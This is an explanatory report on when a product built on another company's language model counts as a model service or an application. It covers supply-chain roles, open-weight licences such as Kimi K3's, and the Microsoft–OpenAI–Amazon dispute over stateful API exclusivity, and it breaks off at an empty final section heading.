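# When a product built on someone else's language model is classified as a model service or as an application

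## The companies between a trained model and its user

Many artificial intelligence (AI) products run on a language model that another company trained. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. Most companies that build these products rent access to a finished model or download one, so a bank's chatbot, a programming tool and a lawyer's drafting assistant may all use the same model. Laws, licences, contracts and courts broadly classify these companies as either suppliers of a model or sellers of an application with a model inside. The two are hard to separate because a company may add anything from a logo to months of further training.

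The classification affects licensing, regulation and liability. It can decide whether a company needs permission to use a model and owes licence fees. For instance, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires large "Model as a Service" businesses to sign a separate agreement. The classification also determines regulatory duties, because the European Union's AI Act places different obligations on suppliers of general-purpose models and sellers of finished systems. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes these obligations role by role. Finally, the classification affects who pays when the product causes harm, which is harder to determine when many organisations produce and run a system jointly, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026).

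### Who does what

The chain starts with the model developer, the company that trains a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. Some developers keep their weights private, while others publish them as open weights, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Kimi K3's open weights, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes.

Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference, and a company that does this for customers is a host. The host loads the model's weights onto its own or rented computers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer is often also the host, but one model can have several hosts. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) lists OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon's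 Bedrock service as three ways for software companies to access OpenAI's model.

A relay has neither a model nor the computers to run one. It passes requests to a model that someone else hosts and returns the answers, perhaps with one bill for many models. Other firms work in the middle of the chain without dealing directly with the end user. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the people and firms with a stake in AI supply chains, includes among them specialists in data processing, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) and monitoring.

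The next company is the application company, which offers a product built on a model it did not train. Its customer is the user. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add a role beyond the user called the recipient, who experiences what the AI does but has no part in producing it. If a law firm uses an AI product to mark up a supply contract, the recipient is the supplier on the other side.

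One company can hold several of these roles. For example, in legal software, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each launched an offering between May and October 2026, according to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). OpenAI is therefore a developer, a host and an application company. Harvey, a legal AI company, tested GPT-6 Astra early and judged it a significant improvement on complex legal tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Yet OpenAI now sells a legal configuration of the same model, and Harvey also offers its product as a plugin inside Microsoft's Copilot, alongside Microsoft's own contract review.

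Cen and colleagues treat the supply chain as a network rather than a line. Starting from 36 model developers, they collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map still leaves out private deals, in which companies often settle who may do what with a model.

Knowledge is also spread along the chain. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use them, while users understand their own purposes but may not know the models' faults. The application company between them sends inputs and receives outputs, often without being able to see the model's inner workings. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes this point about AI supply chains generally. A rule that puts every duty on one company will therefore make it responsible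 for things it cannot see.

### Why "provider" is a confusing word

In Amazon's and Microsoft's technical documentation, a "model provider" is the company that developed the model. The definitions that accompany the EU AI Act's *Article 25* use "provider" more broadly, for anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name. The seller of a contract assistant can therefore be a provider without having trained a model. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for non-personal purposes, which here is the law firm using the assistant.

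Reed and colleagues find these definitions unhelpful. They call the law firm the user and use "deployer" only for the company in the middle that adapts the model, so the application company is a deployer in their terms but a provider under the Act. Statutes also differ from one another. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply "provider" to anyone who uses the technology to offer a generative AI service, including through an API.

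This report uses the names model developer, host, relay and application company to avoid this clash. From here on, "provider" and "deployer" are legal terms, and each appears with the law that defines it.

### What happens to a single request

Suppose a lawyer uploads a draft supply agreement to a contract assistant and types, "Is the liability cap acceptable?" The text that reaches the model may run to dozens of pages, even though the lawyer typed only five words.

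The application company's software puts that text together. This software, called a harness, surrounds a model and gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness starts with hidden instructions that the company wrote in advance, for example to act as a commercial lawyer for the buyer, to quote the clause under discussion and to decline questions about other subjects. It then searches a store of documents for relevant passages, such as the customer's policy on liability caps and the caps in its last ten supply contracts, and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, the harness adds the lawyer's question and the draft agreement. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* mentions that an application may add both retrieved content and hidden instructions ("metaprompts") to a prompt.

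The package reaches the host through the API, either directly or via a relay. Customers can use OpenAI's models on Azure through Microsoft's Foundry service. According to Microsoft, the host's software on Foundry checks the prompt and the model's answer for harmful content in real time and filters them at thresholds set in the configuration. The model runs inference between the two checks and stores neither the prompt nor the answer. If the lawyer asks a follow-up question, the harness has to resend the earlier exchange, unless the company has turned on the host's optional history storage.

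The answer returns to the harness, which can change it before the lawyer sees it. The harness might check that each quoted clause appears in the agreement, or convert a suggestion into an edit. In Microsoft's legal product, Ambrogi writes, Copilot generates the change to a clause and Word applies it as a tracked change, which the lawyer can accept or reject. By Microsoft's count, more than 1,800 users of an early version generated nearly 100,000 edits in six months and kept about 70% of them.

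Who can read the lawyer's text depends more on who hosts the model than on who developed it. When Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model on Foundry, OpenAI cannot see the prompts or answers. Amazon keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The host may still read the text. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon keeps inputs and outputs for human review. Some developers require such review as a condition of access to their models, so they can influence how a request is handled without seeing it.

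The arrangement is different when a customer buys Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that summarises the documentation, Anthropic processes the prompts and runs the models on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the API. On that description, Microsoft's role in the sale is closer to that of a relay than a host, though the customer signs in to the same service either way.

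### Six versions of one contract assistant

The categories are easier to compare using one invented product, an assistant that reviews contracts. The customer submits a draft and gets back a list of risky clauses. The company selling the assistant could build it in six ways.

| Version | What the company adds | Who runs the model | Who trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay | An account, a bill and a forwarding service | An outside host | The developer |
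| 2. Thin chat window | A branded page with a text box | An outside host | The developer |
| 3. Document assistant | Hidden instructions and document retrieval | An outside host | The developer |
| 4. Agent | Planning, tools and the power to act in the customer's systems | An outside host | The developer |
| 5. Lightly fine-tuned model | A small amount of further training on open weights | The company | The developer, with small changes by the company |
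| 6. Heavily retrained model | Most of the total training effort | The company, or a host it hires | Mostly the company, from the developer's starting point |

The relay and the thin chat window differ mainly in who uses them. A relay's customers connect their own software to it and can use the model for anything, while people using the chat window type into a page that carries the company's name. In both cases the model receives little beyond what the customer wrote, and a customer with an account at the host could get much the same answers directly from the host.

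In version 3, the answers begin to depend on the company's work. The same model, given the customer's negotiating policy and past contracts, will flag clauses that it would otherwise pass. People could disagree about how substantial this work is. Ambrogi reports that Microsoft built its legal skills with the help of legal engineers and presents them as more than prompts on top of a general-purpose model. A sceptic could answer that instructions and retrieved documents are still text in a prompt, and that a competitor could copy the design in weeks. Some classification tests give this work a lot of weight, while others ignore it.

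Version 4 turns the product into an agent. Reed and colleagues identify three features that separate an agent from an ordinary chatbot: the user sets the goal and the AI chooses the means, the AI can call on tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly on outside systems. Told to renew the supply contracts that expire this quarter, the agent would search the contract store, compare terms, edit the drafts and email them to the suppliers. The request cycle becomes a loop in which the model outputs an instruction to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A single attempt at one of the legal tasks Harvey uses to train its agents can take more than 1,000 turns. The developer's weights are still unchanged, but the agent can now email a mistake to a supplier before any lawyer has read it.

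In version 5 the company alters the model itself. Harvey came close to this with Tenet, a research preview based on Kimi K3. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. To adapt a large table of weights W, LoRA trains two thin tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. In Tenet, the shorter side of each thin table was 64 numbers long. Training took two months and used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips and about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a client file and a marking scheme. On Harvey's own benchmark of legal work, Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original Kimi K3. The word "lightly" therefore describes how the company changed the model, and is a poor guide to how useful the change was or the resources it required.

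Tenet's training fits version 5, but its hosting may not, because Harvey trained it with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models and rents out the means to train them. Self-hosting is also a matter of degree. Microsoft distinguishes a model that it hosts and manages, a model on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages, and a model that the customer downloads and can run anywhere. In the last case, the customer alone is responsible for data processing. A company that runs downloaded weights on machines it rents by the hour would probably say that it hosts the model, and the owner of the machines might agree.

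The closest real counterpart to version 6 is Composer 2, a model that the coding-tool company Cursor released in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi in it, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing effort behind the final model had gone into that base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Three companies were still involved, since Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks' training and inference platform, under what Moonshot described as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor built its next release, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi weights, but it is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. With that model, Cursor would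 be a model developer in the ordinary sense, because it would no longer be building on another company's model.

A product can span more than one row of the table. Fireworks AI tested a legal agent in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.1, handled most of the work and called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for advice on subtasks where that improved the outcome. Together, the two models met every marking criterion on 18 of 100 tasks and cost $368, while Claude alone did so on 14 tasks and cost $954. A contract assistant built this way could run one model on the company's own machines and, during the same review, send part of the customer's contract to a model that another company hosts.

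## How open-weight licences separate hosting a model from embedding it

A company that sells a contract assistant built on downloaded weights needs a licence from the model's developer. Many developers use standard software licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let anyone run, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. In 2026 several leading Chinese developers moved to stricter terms of their own, as Brand and Lambert noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026). Some of the new licences impose their main obligations on companies that sell access to the model and largely exempt companies that build something with it, so their wording has to separate hosting a model from embedding it. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, released with the weights in July 2026, does so in one short definition.

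### The Kimi K3 licence clause by clause

The full licence is on the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. It starts with a broad, MIT-style grant that lets anyone with a copy run, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge. Of the five conditions that follow, the first requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey the law, and the fifth disclaims warranties and liability. The other three determine who has further obligations to Moonshot.

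Condition 2 defines a company as providing Model as a Service when it gives a third party access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning in a way that lets the third party "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The licence gives an API as an example. A programmer who connects to a hosted model through an API writes the whole prompt (the inputs), can often set how varied the answers are (a parameter), and may upload examples for fine-tuning (training data). Control over any one of these is enough. "Parameters" could also mean the model's weights, since engineers use the word for both.

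Moonshot does not say how much control is "meaningful". Nearly every AI product gives users some control over the inputs. For example, a lawyer who types a question into the contract assistant has written part of the prompt. Whether a product counts as a model service therefore depends mostly on two exclusions. The embedding exclusion covers "end-user products with model capabilities solely embedded within specific features or harnesses", and the relaying exclusion covers "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others".

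A company in the Model as a Service business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The licence does not limit this to revenue from model services, although *免费的代价*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, describes it that way. A supermarket chain with $500 million in grocery sales would therefore exceed the threshold even if it earned only $50,000 from renting out a language model. The word "any" also suggests that a company still needs the agreement if its revenue once exceeded the threshold and later fell.

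Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Exceeding it only triggers negotiation, and the licence sets no fee.

Condition 3 applies to application companies as well as hosts. A commercial product that uses K3 must prominently show the name "Kimi K3" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These thresholds apply to each product separately, while the $20 million threshold in condition 2 applies to the combined revenue of a whole corporate group.

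Condition 4 lifts both duties for use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners", and for internal use. Use counts as internal only if the model, its outputs and its capabilities all stay unavailable to third parties. A law firm that runs K3 on its own machines and sends the other side a contract marked up with K3 has arguably made an output available to a third party. Losing the exemption would matter little to a typical firm, which has no hosting business and no product large enough for the display duty.

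### The contract assistant under the licence

Suppose a company builds all six versions of the contract assistant on K3. It earns more than $20 million a year, and neither it nor any affiliate has another AI business. The table shows how the definition most plausibly applies.

| Version | Model as a Service? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay | No | Another company hosts the model, and the relay only forwards requests |
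| 2. Thin chat window | Probably not | The page forwards requests to an outside host and adds almost nothing |
| 3. Document assistant | No | Customers get the model only as part of contract review |
| 4. Agent | No, unless customers can use the model outside the agent | The embedding exclusion names harnesses |
| 5. Lightly fine-tuned model | No, unless customers can also call or train the model themselves | Customers still get only contract review |
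| 6. Heavily retrained model | Same as version 5 | The licence covers derivative works, however much retraining went into them |

The relay gives its customers the most control over the model but still doesn't need an agreement with Moonshot. This makes sense if Moonshot wants only one company handling each request to need an agreement, since the host behind the relay already needs one. In version 5, the company runs the weights on its own machines, but the licence doesn't define this as a hosting business. The result depends on what customers can do with the model, so owning the computers or retraining the weights doesn't change it.

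The classification of a thin chat window is less certain than the table suggests. If the company adds nothing to the model, it can claim the window is a relay. Once it adds document retrieval and contract templates, it can claim to embed the model in a feature. A chat page with a few hidden instructions about tone falls between the two, because it does slightly more than forward requests but has no specific feature.

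In the first four versions, the licence might not bind the company. It grants rights to a person "obtaining a copy" of the software, and a company that sends requests to an outside host never obtains one. But Moonshot exempted people who use K3 through certified partners, which suggests it thought the conditions could otherwise apply to them. The company can avoid this uncertainty by buying from a certified partner.

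Later additions could turn version 5 into a model service. Large customers may ask to fine-tune the assistant on their past contracts, which would give them control over training data. Others may want an API so that their software can query the company's model. The company could argue that customer fine-tuning is just another feature of a contract product, but the licence lists a general-purpose API as an example of Model as a Service. If the company adds one, it needs Moonshot's agreement for every commercial use of K3, including the original assistant.

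### Chat products, model menus and corporate groups

The wording is hardest to apply to a general chat product. Suppose a company downloads K3, runs it on its own machines and lets the public ask it anything. Users write the prompts, and the company cannot claim to be relaying them, because it hosts the model itself. It can avoid being classified as a model service only by arguing that a chat page is a "specific" feature or harness.

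A company offering a general chat product could reasonably argue that its software is a harness. The software adds hidden instructions, keeps track of the conversation and limits what the model will do, which is roughly what engineers mean by the term. The display condition also supports the argument, because it requires only a name on the screen and a general chat product is an obvious candidate for 100 million monthly users. Moonshot could answer that a chat box open to any request is the opposite of a specific feature. If any software around the model counted as a harness, the words "solely" and "specific" would add nothing.

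The Qwen Community License 1.0, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives some support to the chat company. It uses the same "meaningful control" test and has no embedding exclusion, but it adds a separate category for coding and office assistants. That category would be almost redundant if the control test already covered every product with a prompt box. However, Qwen's drafting is weak evidence of what Moonshot meant, so a chat company with large revenue would take a risk by relying on this reading.

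A coding tool that lets users choose among several models is easier to classify. Picking K3 from a menu gives the user no extra control over K3's inputs or settings. The tool's software assembles the prompt from the user's files and carries out the model's commands, so K3 operates inside a harness. The classification changes if the company hosts K3 itself and gives users a key to call it from their own programs, because the tool then includes an API.

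Microsoft's sale of K3 through its Foundry platform is a borderline case for the relaying exclusion. Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks AI supplies the inference software and computing capacity, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's listing, *FW-Kimi-K3*, describes the service as a non-Microsoft product and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems. The arrangement looks like relaying, although Moonshot could argue that billing and governance go beyond "mere" forwarding.

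Microsoft hosts other language models for customers on the same platform, even if it only relays K3. The licence's definition of Model as a Service covers access to any language model, so hosting those models counts. Microsoft as a company therefore meets both parts of the test, whatever it does with K3. If Fireworks is a certified partner, the certified-partner exemption protects Microsoft more reliably than the relaying exclusion.

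The same logic can apply to a small company in a larger group. Suppose the seller of version 5 earns $2 million a year, and its parent owns a cloud business that rents out an unrelated open model. Together they earn $30 million. The seller must then sign an agreement "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose", even though its own product is not Model as a Service. An independent company could sell an identical assistant without an agreement, even if it earned $2 billion a year. The clause thus classifies companies as well as products, because one hosting business anywhere in the group changes the terms for everything the group sells.

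It also makes the boundary of the group important, but the licence does not define "affiliates". A start-up that is 30% owned by a cloud company cannot tell from the text whether that company counts as its affiliate. Brand and Lambert criticise the same omission in the licence for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), but point out that its Chinese version at least uses a term that Chinese law defines.

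### Other developers' tests

Most earlier licences with a size limit made no distinction between hosting and embedding. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), Meta's licence for Llama 4 required a company to request a licence from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. The test applies only on the release date, so a company with 600 million users that day could grow to 900 million without asking. The limit therefore keeps the model from a few companies that were already very large, however they want to use it.

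The French developer Mistral set a revenue limit in the licence for its coding model Devstral 2. Willison quotes the clause in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026). A company has no rights under the licence if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The restriction also covers modified versions, including those from third parties. A large bank that wanted Devstral 2 only for its own programmers would therefore have no right to use it, while its internal use would be free under the K3 licence.

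MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has changed its licence terms several times. IntuitionLabs reports that it released M1 under Apache 2.0 and required only that large users of M2 display the model's name. For M2.7, it prohibited all commercial use without prior written authorisation, according to the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB. MiniMax relaxed the terms for M3. Commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3", but they need written authorisation only if the products that use the model bring in more than $20 million a year. Smaller commercial users send a one-time notice. Several users on Hugging Face, which distributes the weights, thanked MiniMax for the change, though one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous.

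Z.ai's GLM-5.3 licence keeps Moonshot's definition of hosting but attaches a different consequence to it. Companies that host the model and have group revenue above $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai, which determines the review's scope and method. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian firm noze, the licence also keeps both of Moonshot's exclusions. noze concludes that for companies of ordinary size it works like the MIT licence. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence.

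Qwen's Community License restricts applications more than any of the other licences that single out hosts. Any company that has a Model as a Service business or sells an "AI Work Assistant" needs a separate licence, whatever its revenue. An AI Work Assistant is an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office productivity. The licence exempts single-purpose tools, assistants for other fields, and assistants that are features of products with a different main purpose. Versions 3 and 5 of the contract assistant would probably qualify as single-purpose tools. Version 4, which searches files, edits documents and sends emails, looks more like office software. Alibaba uses the same two categories for its larger Qwen3.8-Max model but sets a threshold of $50 million in revenue over 12 months, as eWeek reported in August 2026.

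| Licence | What triggers the main restriction | Consequence | Separate rule for hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | More than 700 million monthly users at release, counting affiliates | Request a licence from Meta | No |
| Devstral 2 | More than $20 million in company revenue in the preceding month | No rights under the licence | No |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial use | Written authorisation | No |
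| MiniMax M3 | More than $20 million a year from products using the model | Written authorisation | No |
| Qwen Community 1.0 | A hosting business, or a coding or office assistant | Separate licence | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | A hosting business and more than $20 million in group revenue over 12 months | Separate agreement | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | A hosting business and more than $10 billion in group revenue over 12 months | Security review | Yes |

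One licence can therefore allow a product that another does not. If the contract assistant in version 5 earned $25 million a month, the company could not use Devstral 2 under its public licence, and it would need MiniMax's authorisation to use M3. It could use K3 without permission if it showed the model's name.

Some Western developers have moved the other way. Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta have both switched to Apache 2.0 from the custom terms they used for Gemma and Llama, so the user threshold that made Llama's licence well known is no longer Meta's practice.

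### Cursor and the Kimi K2.5 display clause

Moonshot's earlier licences did not single out hosts. It released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Willison quotes the condition, which requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface. This was the public licence in March 2026, when Cursor released Composer 2, which was built on K2.5.

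The clause covers derivative works, so the duty still applied even though Cursor's own training accounted for most of the computing effort. The clause also covers any product for which the licensee uses the software, including a larger coding tool with Composer 2 inside it, so the relevant revenue was most plausibly that of the whole tool. The threshold of $20 million a month equals $240 million a year. If the tool's revenue was above that level, the public licence required Cursor to display Kimi's name on the screen. Users had to discover the connection themselves, which suggests that Cursor had not displayed the name prominently.

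That does not establish a breach, since Moonshot described Cursor's access through Fireworks as authorised. A copyright owner can agree different terms with a particular customer, and Moonshot has since done so on attribution. When Together AI (2026), another host, announced its partnership with Moonshot in July, it told customers who fine-tune Kimi models that they could remove the attribution the licence requires. Fireworks or Cursor may have had a similar waiver, but Moonshot's description of the access as "authorised" does not by itself show that either did. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base in May, Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) was still discussing what the clause meant for Cursor's compliance.

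Under the K3 licence, a coding tool like Cursor's fits the embedding exclusion fairly well, so Cursor would not need a separate agreement unless it or an affiliate also sold access to a language model. If Cursor used K3 through a certified partner, condition 4 would also exempt it from the display duty. The K2.5 clause that Willison quotes has no such exemption.

### Why developers charge hosts, and what it costs

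The main argument for these clauses is that the developer pays to train a model while a host can download it for free. Interconnected explains that Chinese developers have earned money mainly by selling access through their own APIs, leaving other companies to collect much of the revenue from their open models. Keeping the weights private would prevent this, but Moonshot has benefited from open release, which made it known in the United States. Moonshot also has too few computers to serve everyone who wants K3, and had to pause new sign-ups after the launch. It therefore has reason to let other hosts use the model and ask them for a share of the revenue.

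Moonshot has begun to collect that share. In August 2026 it was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Amazon's Bedrock service added K3 on 21 September, and 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported that revenue sharing with foreign clouds had taken effect, with payments based on use of the model. If other clouds sold $1 billion of Kimi services in a year, Moonshot would receive $200 million at a 20% share and $300 million at 30%, while the hosts paid for most of the computers, according to an illustration in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

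It is also convenient to collect fees from hosts, because they sell the model itself and can usually measure how much customers use it. Collecting from large clouds is more complicated. As 华尔街见闻 points out, a big customer may buy K3 as one item in a discounted annual contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and the parties must then decide how much of the price belongs to K3. Moonshot also needs usage records to check the payments it receives, while the cloud has to protect its customers' data.

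Critics object that such a licence is no longer open source. IntuitionLabs explains that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that restrict business use. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently describing K3 as "open weight" instead. Under the MIT licence, hosts could download a model and start selling access the same day without asking its developer. Now most of them have to negotiate first, and the contract gives the US government a clearer transaction to restrict.

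Customers may lose some price competition. When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering the model through the relay OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. (A token is a word or part of one.) 华尔街见闻 found similar prices a month later and considered this unusual, since hosts with different costs could set their own prices for an open model. It found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the prices.

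Uncertainty about licence terms is a problem even for companies that Moonshot may never intend to charge. Brand and Lambert argue that undefined terms create barriers to adoption when plenty of other models are available. A start-up that chooses K3 for a contract assistant has to consider whether it might later offer an API or be bought by a group that does, which it could ignore with an MIT-licensed model.

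Database companies had tried restricting hosts before. The search database Elasticsearch spent several years under the Server Side Public License (SSPL), one of several licences aimed at cloud companies that sold databases as managed services. Willison notes that Elasticsearch returned to an open-source licence, the AGPL, in 2024, and that the database Redis did the same in May 2025 after its own period under a restrictive one. Developers sometimes decide such restrictions are not worth keeping, as these two did, although neither had to recover the cost of training a large language model.

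Moonshot's bargaining power depends on how easily hosts can replace K3. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the MIT licence and Tencent released a preview of Hy4 under Apache 2.0, so a cloud provider can build a large business on either model without paying its developer. 华尔街见闻 therefore treats 30% as the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, and expects that figure to fall if a cheaper model with a looser licence catches up.

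## How commercial contracts decide whether a product is more than API access

A company that builds on a closed model never receives the weights, so its rights come from a contract for access. Ordinary API contracts govern what an application company may sell, and larger contracts between model developers and cloud providers govern who may host the model. Both kinds of contract have to distinguish access to a model from a product that contains one. Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon disagreed about this distinction in early 2026, over a partnership that came with a $50 billion investment.

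### Microsoft's exclusive right to OpenAI's API

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in the company in 2019, according to Turner in *Microsoft, Amazon Clash Over OpenAI Cloud Rights*. It gave up that position when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but kept an exclusive right to the API. OpenAI (2025) summarised the new terms, under which it could now develop products jointly with other companies. Any resulting API products would be exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while "non-API products" could run on any cloud. As an exception, OpenAI could give US national security customers API access on any cloud. Microsoft's exclusivity would last until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence.

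The summary did not define an API product. A key that lets a programmer send prompts to a GPT model is clearly API access, and a finished consumer app clearly is not. A platform for building agents is harder to classify, because it gives programmers a model along with memory, tools and security controls. Four months later, OpenAI and Amazon announced such a platform.

### Stateless and stateful access

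With a stateless API, the host treats each request as new, so the contract assistant's harness has to resend the earlier exchange with every follow-up question. According to VentureBeat, most developers had used OpenAI's models this way until then. If a lawyer asks ten questions about a 30,000-token draft agreement, the harness sends those 30,000 tokens ten times.

Besides a record of the conversation, an agent needs a way to store its progress, run its tools, handle errors and resume a long task after an interruption. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists these as work that stateless APIs leave to the customer's programmers.

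With stateful access, the supplier's software does this work. The contract assistant would send only the new question and a session identifier. A runtime, the software that keeps an agent going between steps, would look up the earlier exchange, any tool results and the lawyer's permissions. It would then assemble the prompt and run the model. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) compares this to the way ChatGPT remembers past queries. With a traditional API call, the developer pays for an answer without telling OpenAI who is asking or why.

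The model may be identical in both cases. A stateful runtime moves most of the harness from the application company to the supplier, but the model still receives a prompt and returns an answer. Microsoft based its objection on this fact.

### The runtime planned for Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI (2026) announced its partnership with Amazon on 27 February. Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" that used OpenAI's models and sell it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would also become the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents.

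The runtime would work inside the customer's existing AWS environment. Between steps, it would keep the agent's memory, the state of its tools and workflow, its use of the computing environment, and the limits on its identity and permissions. OpenAI suggested using it for customer support across several systems, sales operations, internal IT, and finance processes that need approvals.

Customers could already assemble something similar to the joint product. Amazon sold a set of components called AgentCore, which included memory, a safe place to run code and permission controls. AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the technology newsletter Stratechery that some customers combined these with direct calls to OpenAI's models outside Bedrock. The joint product also used AgentCore components, so much of what it added was integration. Customers would no longer have to connect the pieces themselves,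 and their data would stay in their AWS environment.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement that nothing in their October terms had changed. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" OpenAI APIs and would host any stateless calls that arose from the work with Amazon. It would also continue to host Frontier itself.

However, the February statement described Microsoft's right differently. The October wording distinguished API products from non-API products, while the February wording distinguished stateless APIs from everything else. An API that stores a customer's conversation history is stateful, but it is still an API. If OpenAI had developed one with Amazon, the October wording would have reserved it for Azure, while the February wording left room to argue that Microsoft's right did not cover it.

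### Whether a memory layer changes what the customer buys

OpenAI held that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access, in which the model keeps no memory between requests. It also believed it could build new products with third parties as long as they were not primarily API offerings, a limit Turner calls a "red line".

Amazon's sales staff could tell customers that OpenAI's models powered the runtime or that the runtime integrated with them, but not that it "enables access to" the models, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026). Thurrott's *Microsoft Could Sue OpenAI for Contract Breach* relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon used the phrase "powered by" OpenAI and avoided the phrase "calling on" its APIs. Careful wording is weak evidence about how a product works, but it suggests that Amazon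 saw the risk of selling plain access.

Microsoft replied that the distinction would fail in practice. According to TechSpot, it argued that nobody could build a working enterprise system of this size without stateless API calls underneath. On this view, a customer who buys the runtime is buying API access with a memory layer on top. Thurrott reports that Microsoft felt the plan would violate the spirit of the agreement, "if not the letter", which suggests some doubt about whether the wording prohibited it.

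Much depended on where the models would run. In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that Microsoft would still earn money if Amazon's side only organised calls to a model on Azure. The joint statement was consistent with that arrangement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, which summarises a report by The Information, describes a runtime whose models would run entirely on AWS. Microsoft's right would then depend on whether an internal call from the runtime to the model counted as a stateless API call.

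Neither reading works well when taken to its limit. If every product that calls a model counts as API access, hardly any AI product could qualify as "non-API", and OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds would mean very little. Microsoft's exclusivity would mean just as little if storing a conversation were enough to make a product non-API, because any cloud could attach a database to a model and sell the result. A more useful test is whether the customer can use the runtime to send the model any input and get the answer back. The Kimi K3 licence uses a similar test, based on the customer's control over inputs. Under that test, a runtime open to any programmer for any task would look much like API access, even if it stored conversations.

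OpenAI's best counterargument is that the surrounding software, or harness, changes what the customer gets. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Stratechery that he no longer thought of the harness and the model as entirely separable, and that when Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did something impressive, he could not always tell which was responsible. He said the two also come together during the later stages of training. If so, a customer who buys the combination gets something the bare API doesn't provide. But this is an argument about added value, which neither the October nor the February wording used as its test.

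### How the dispute ended

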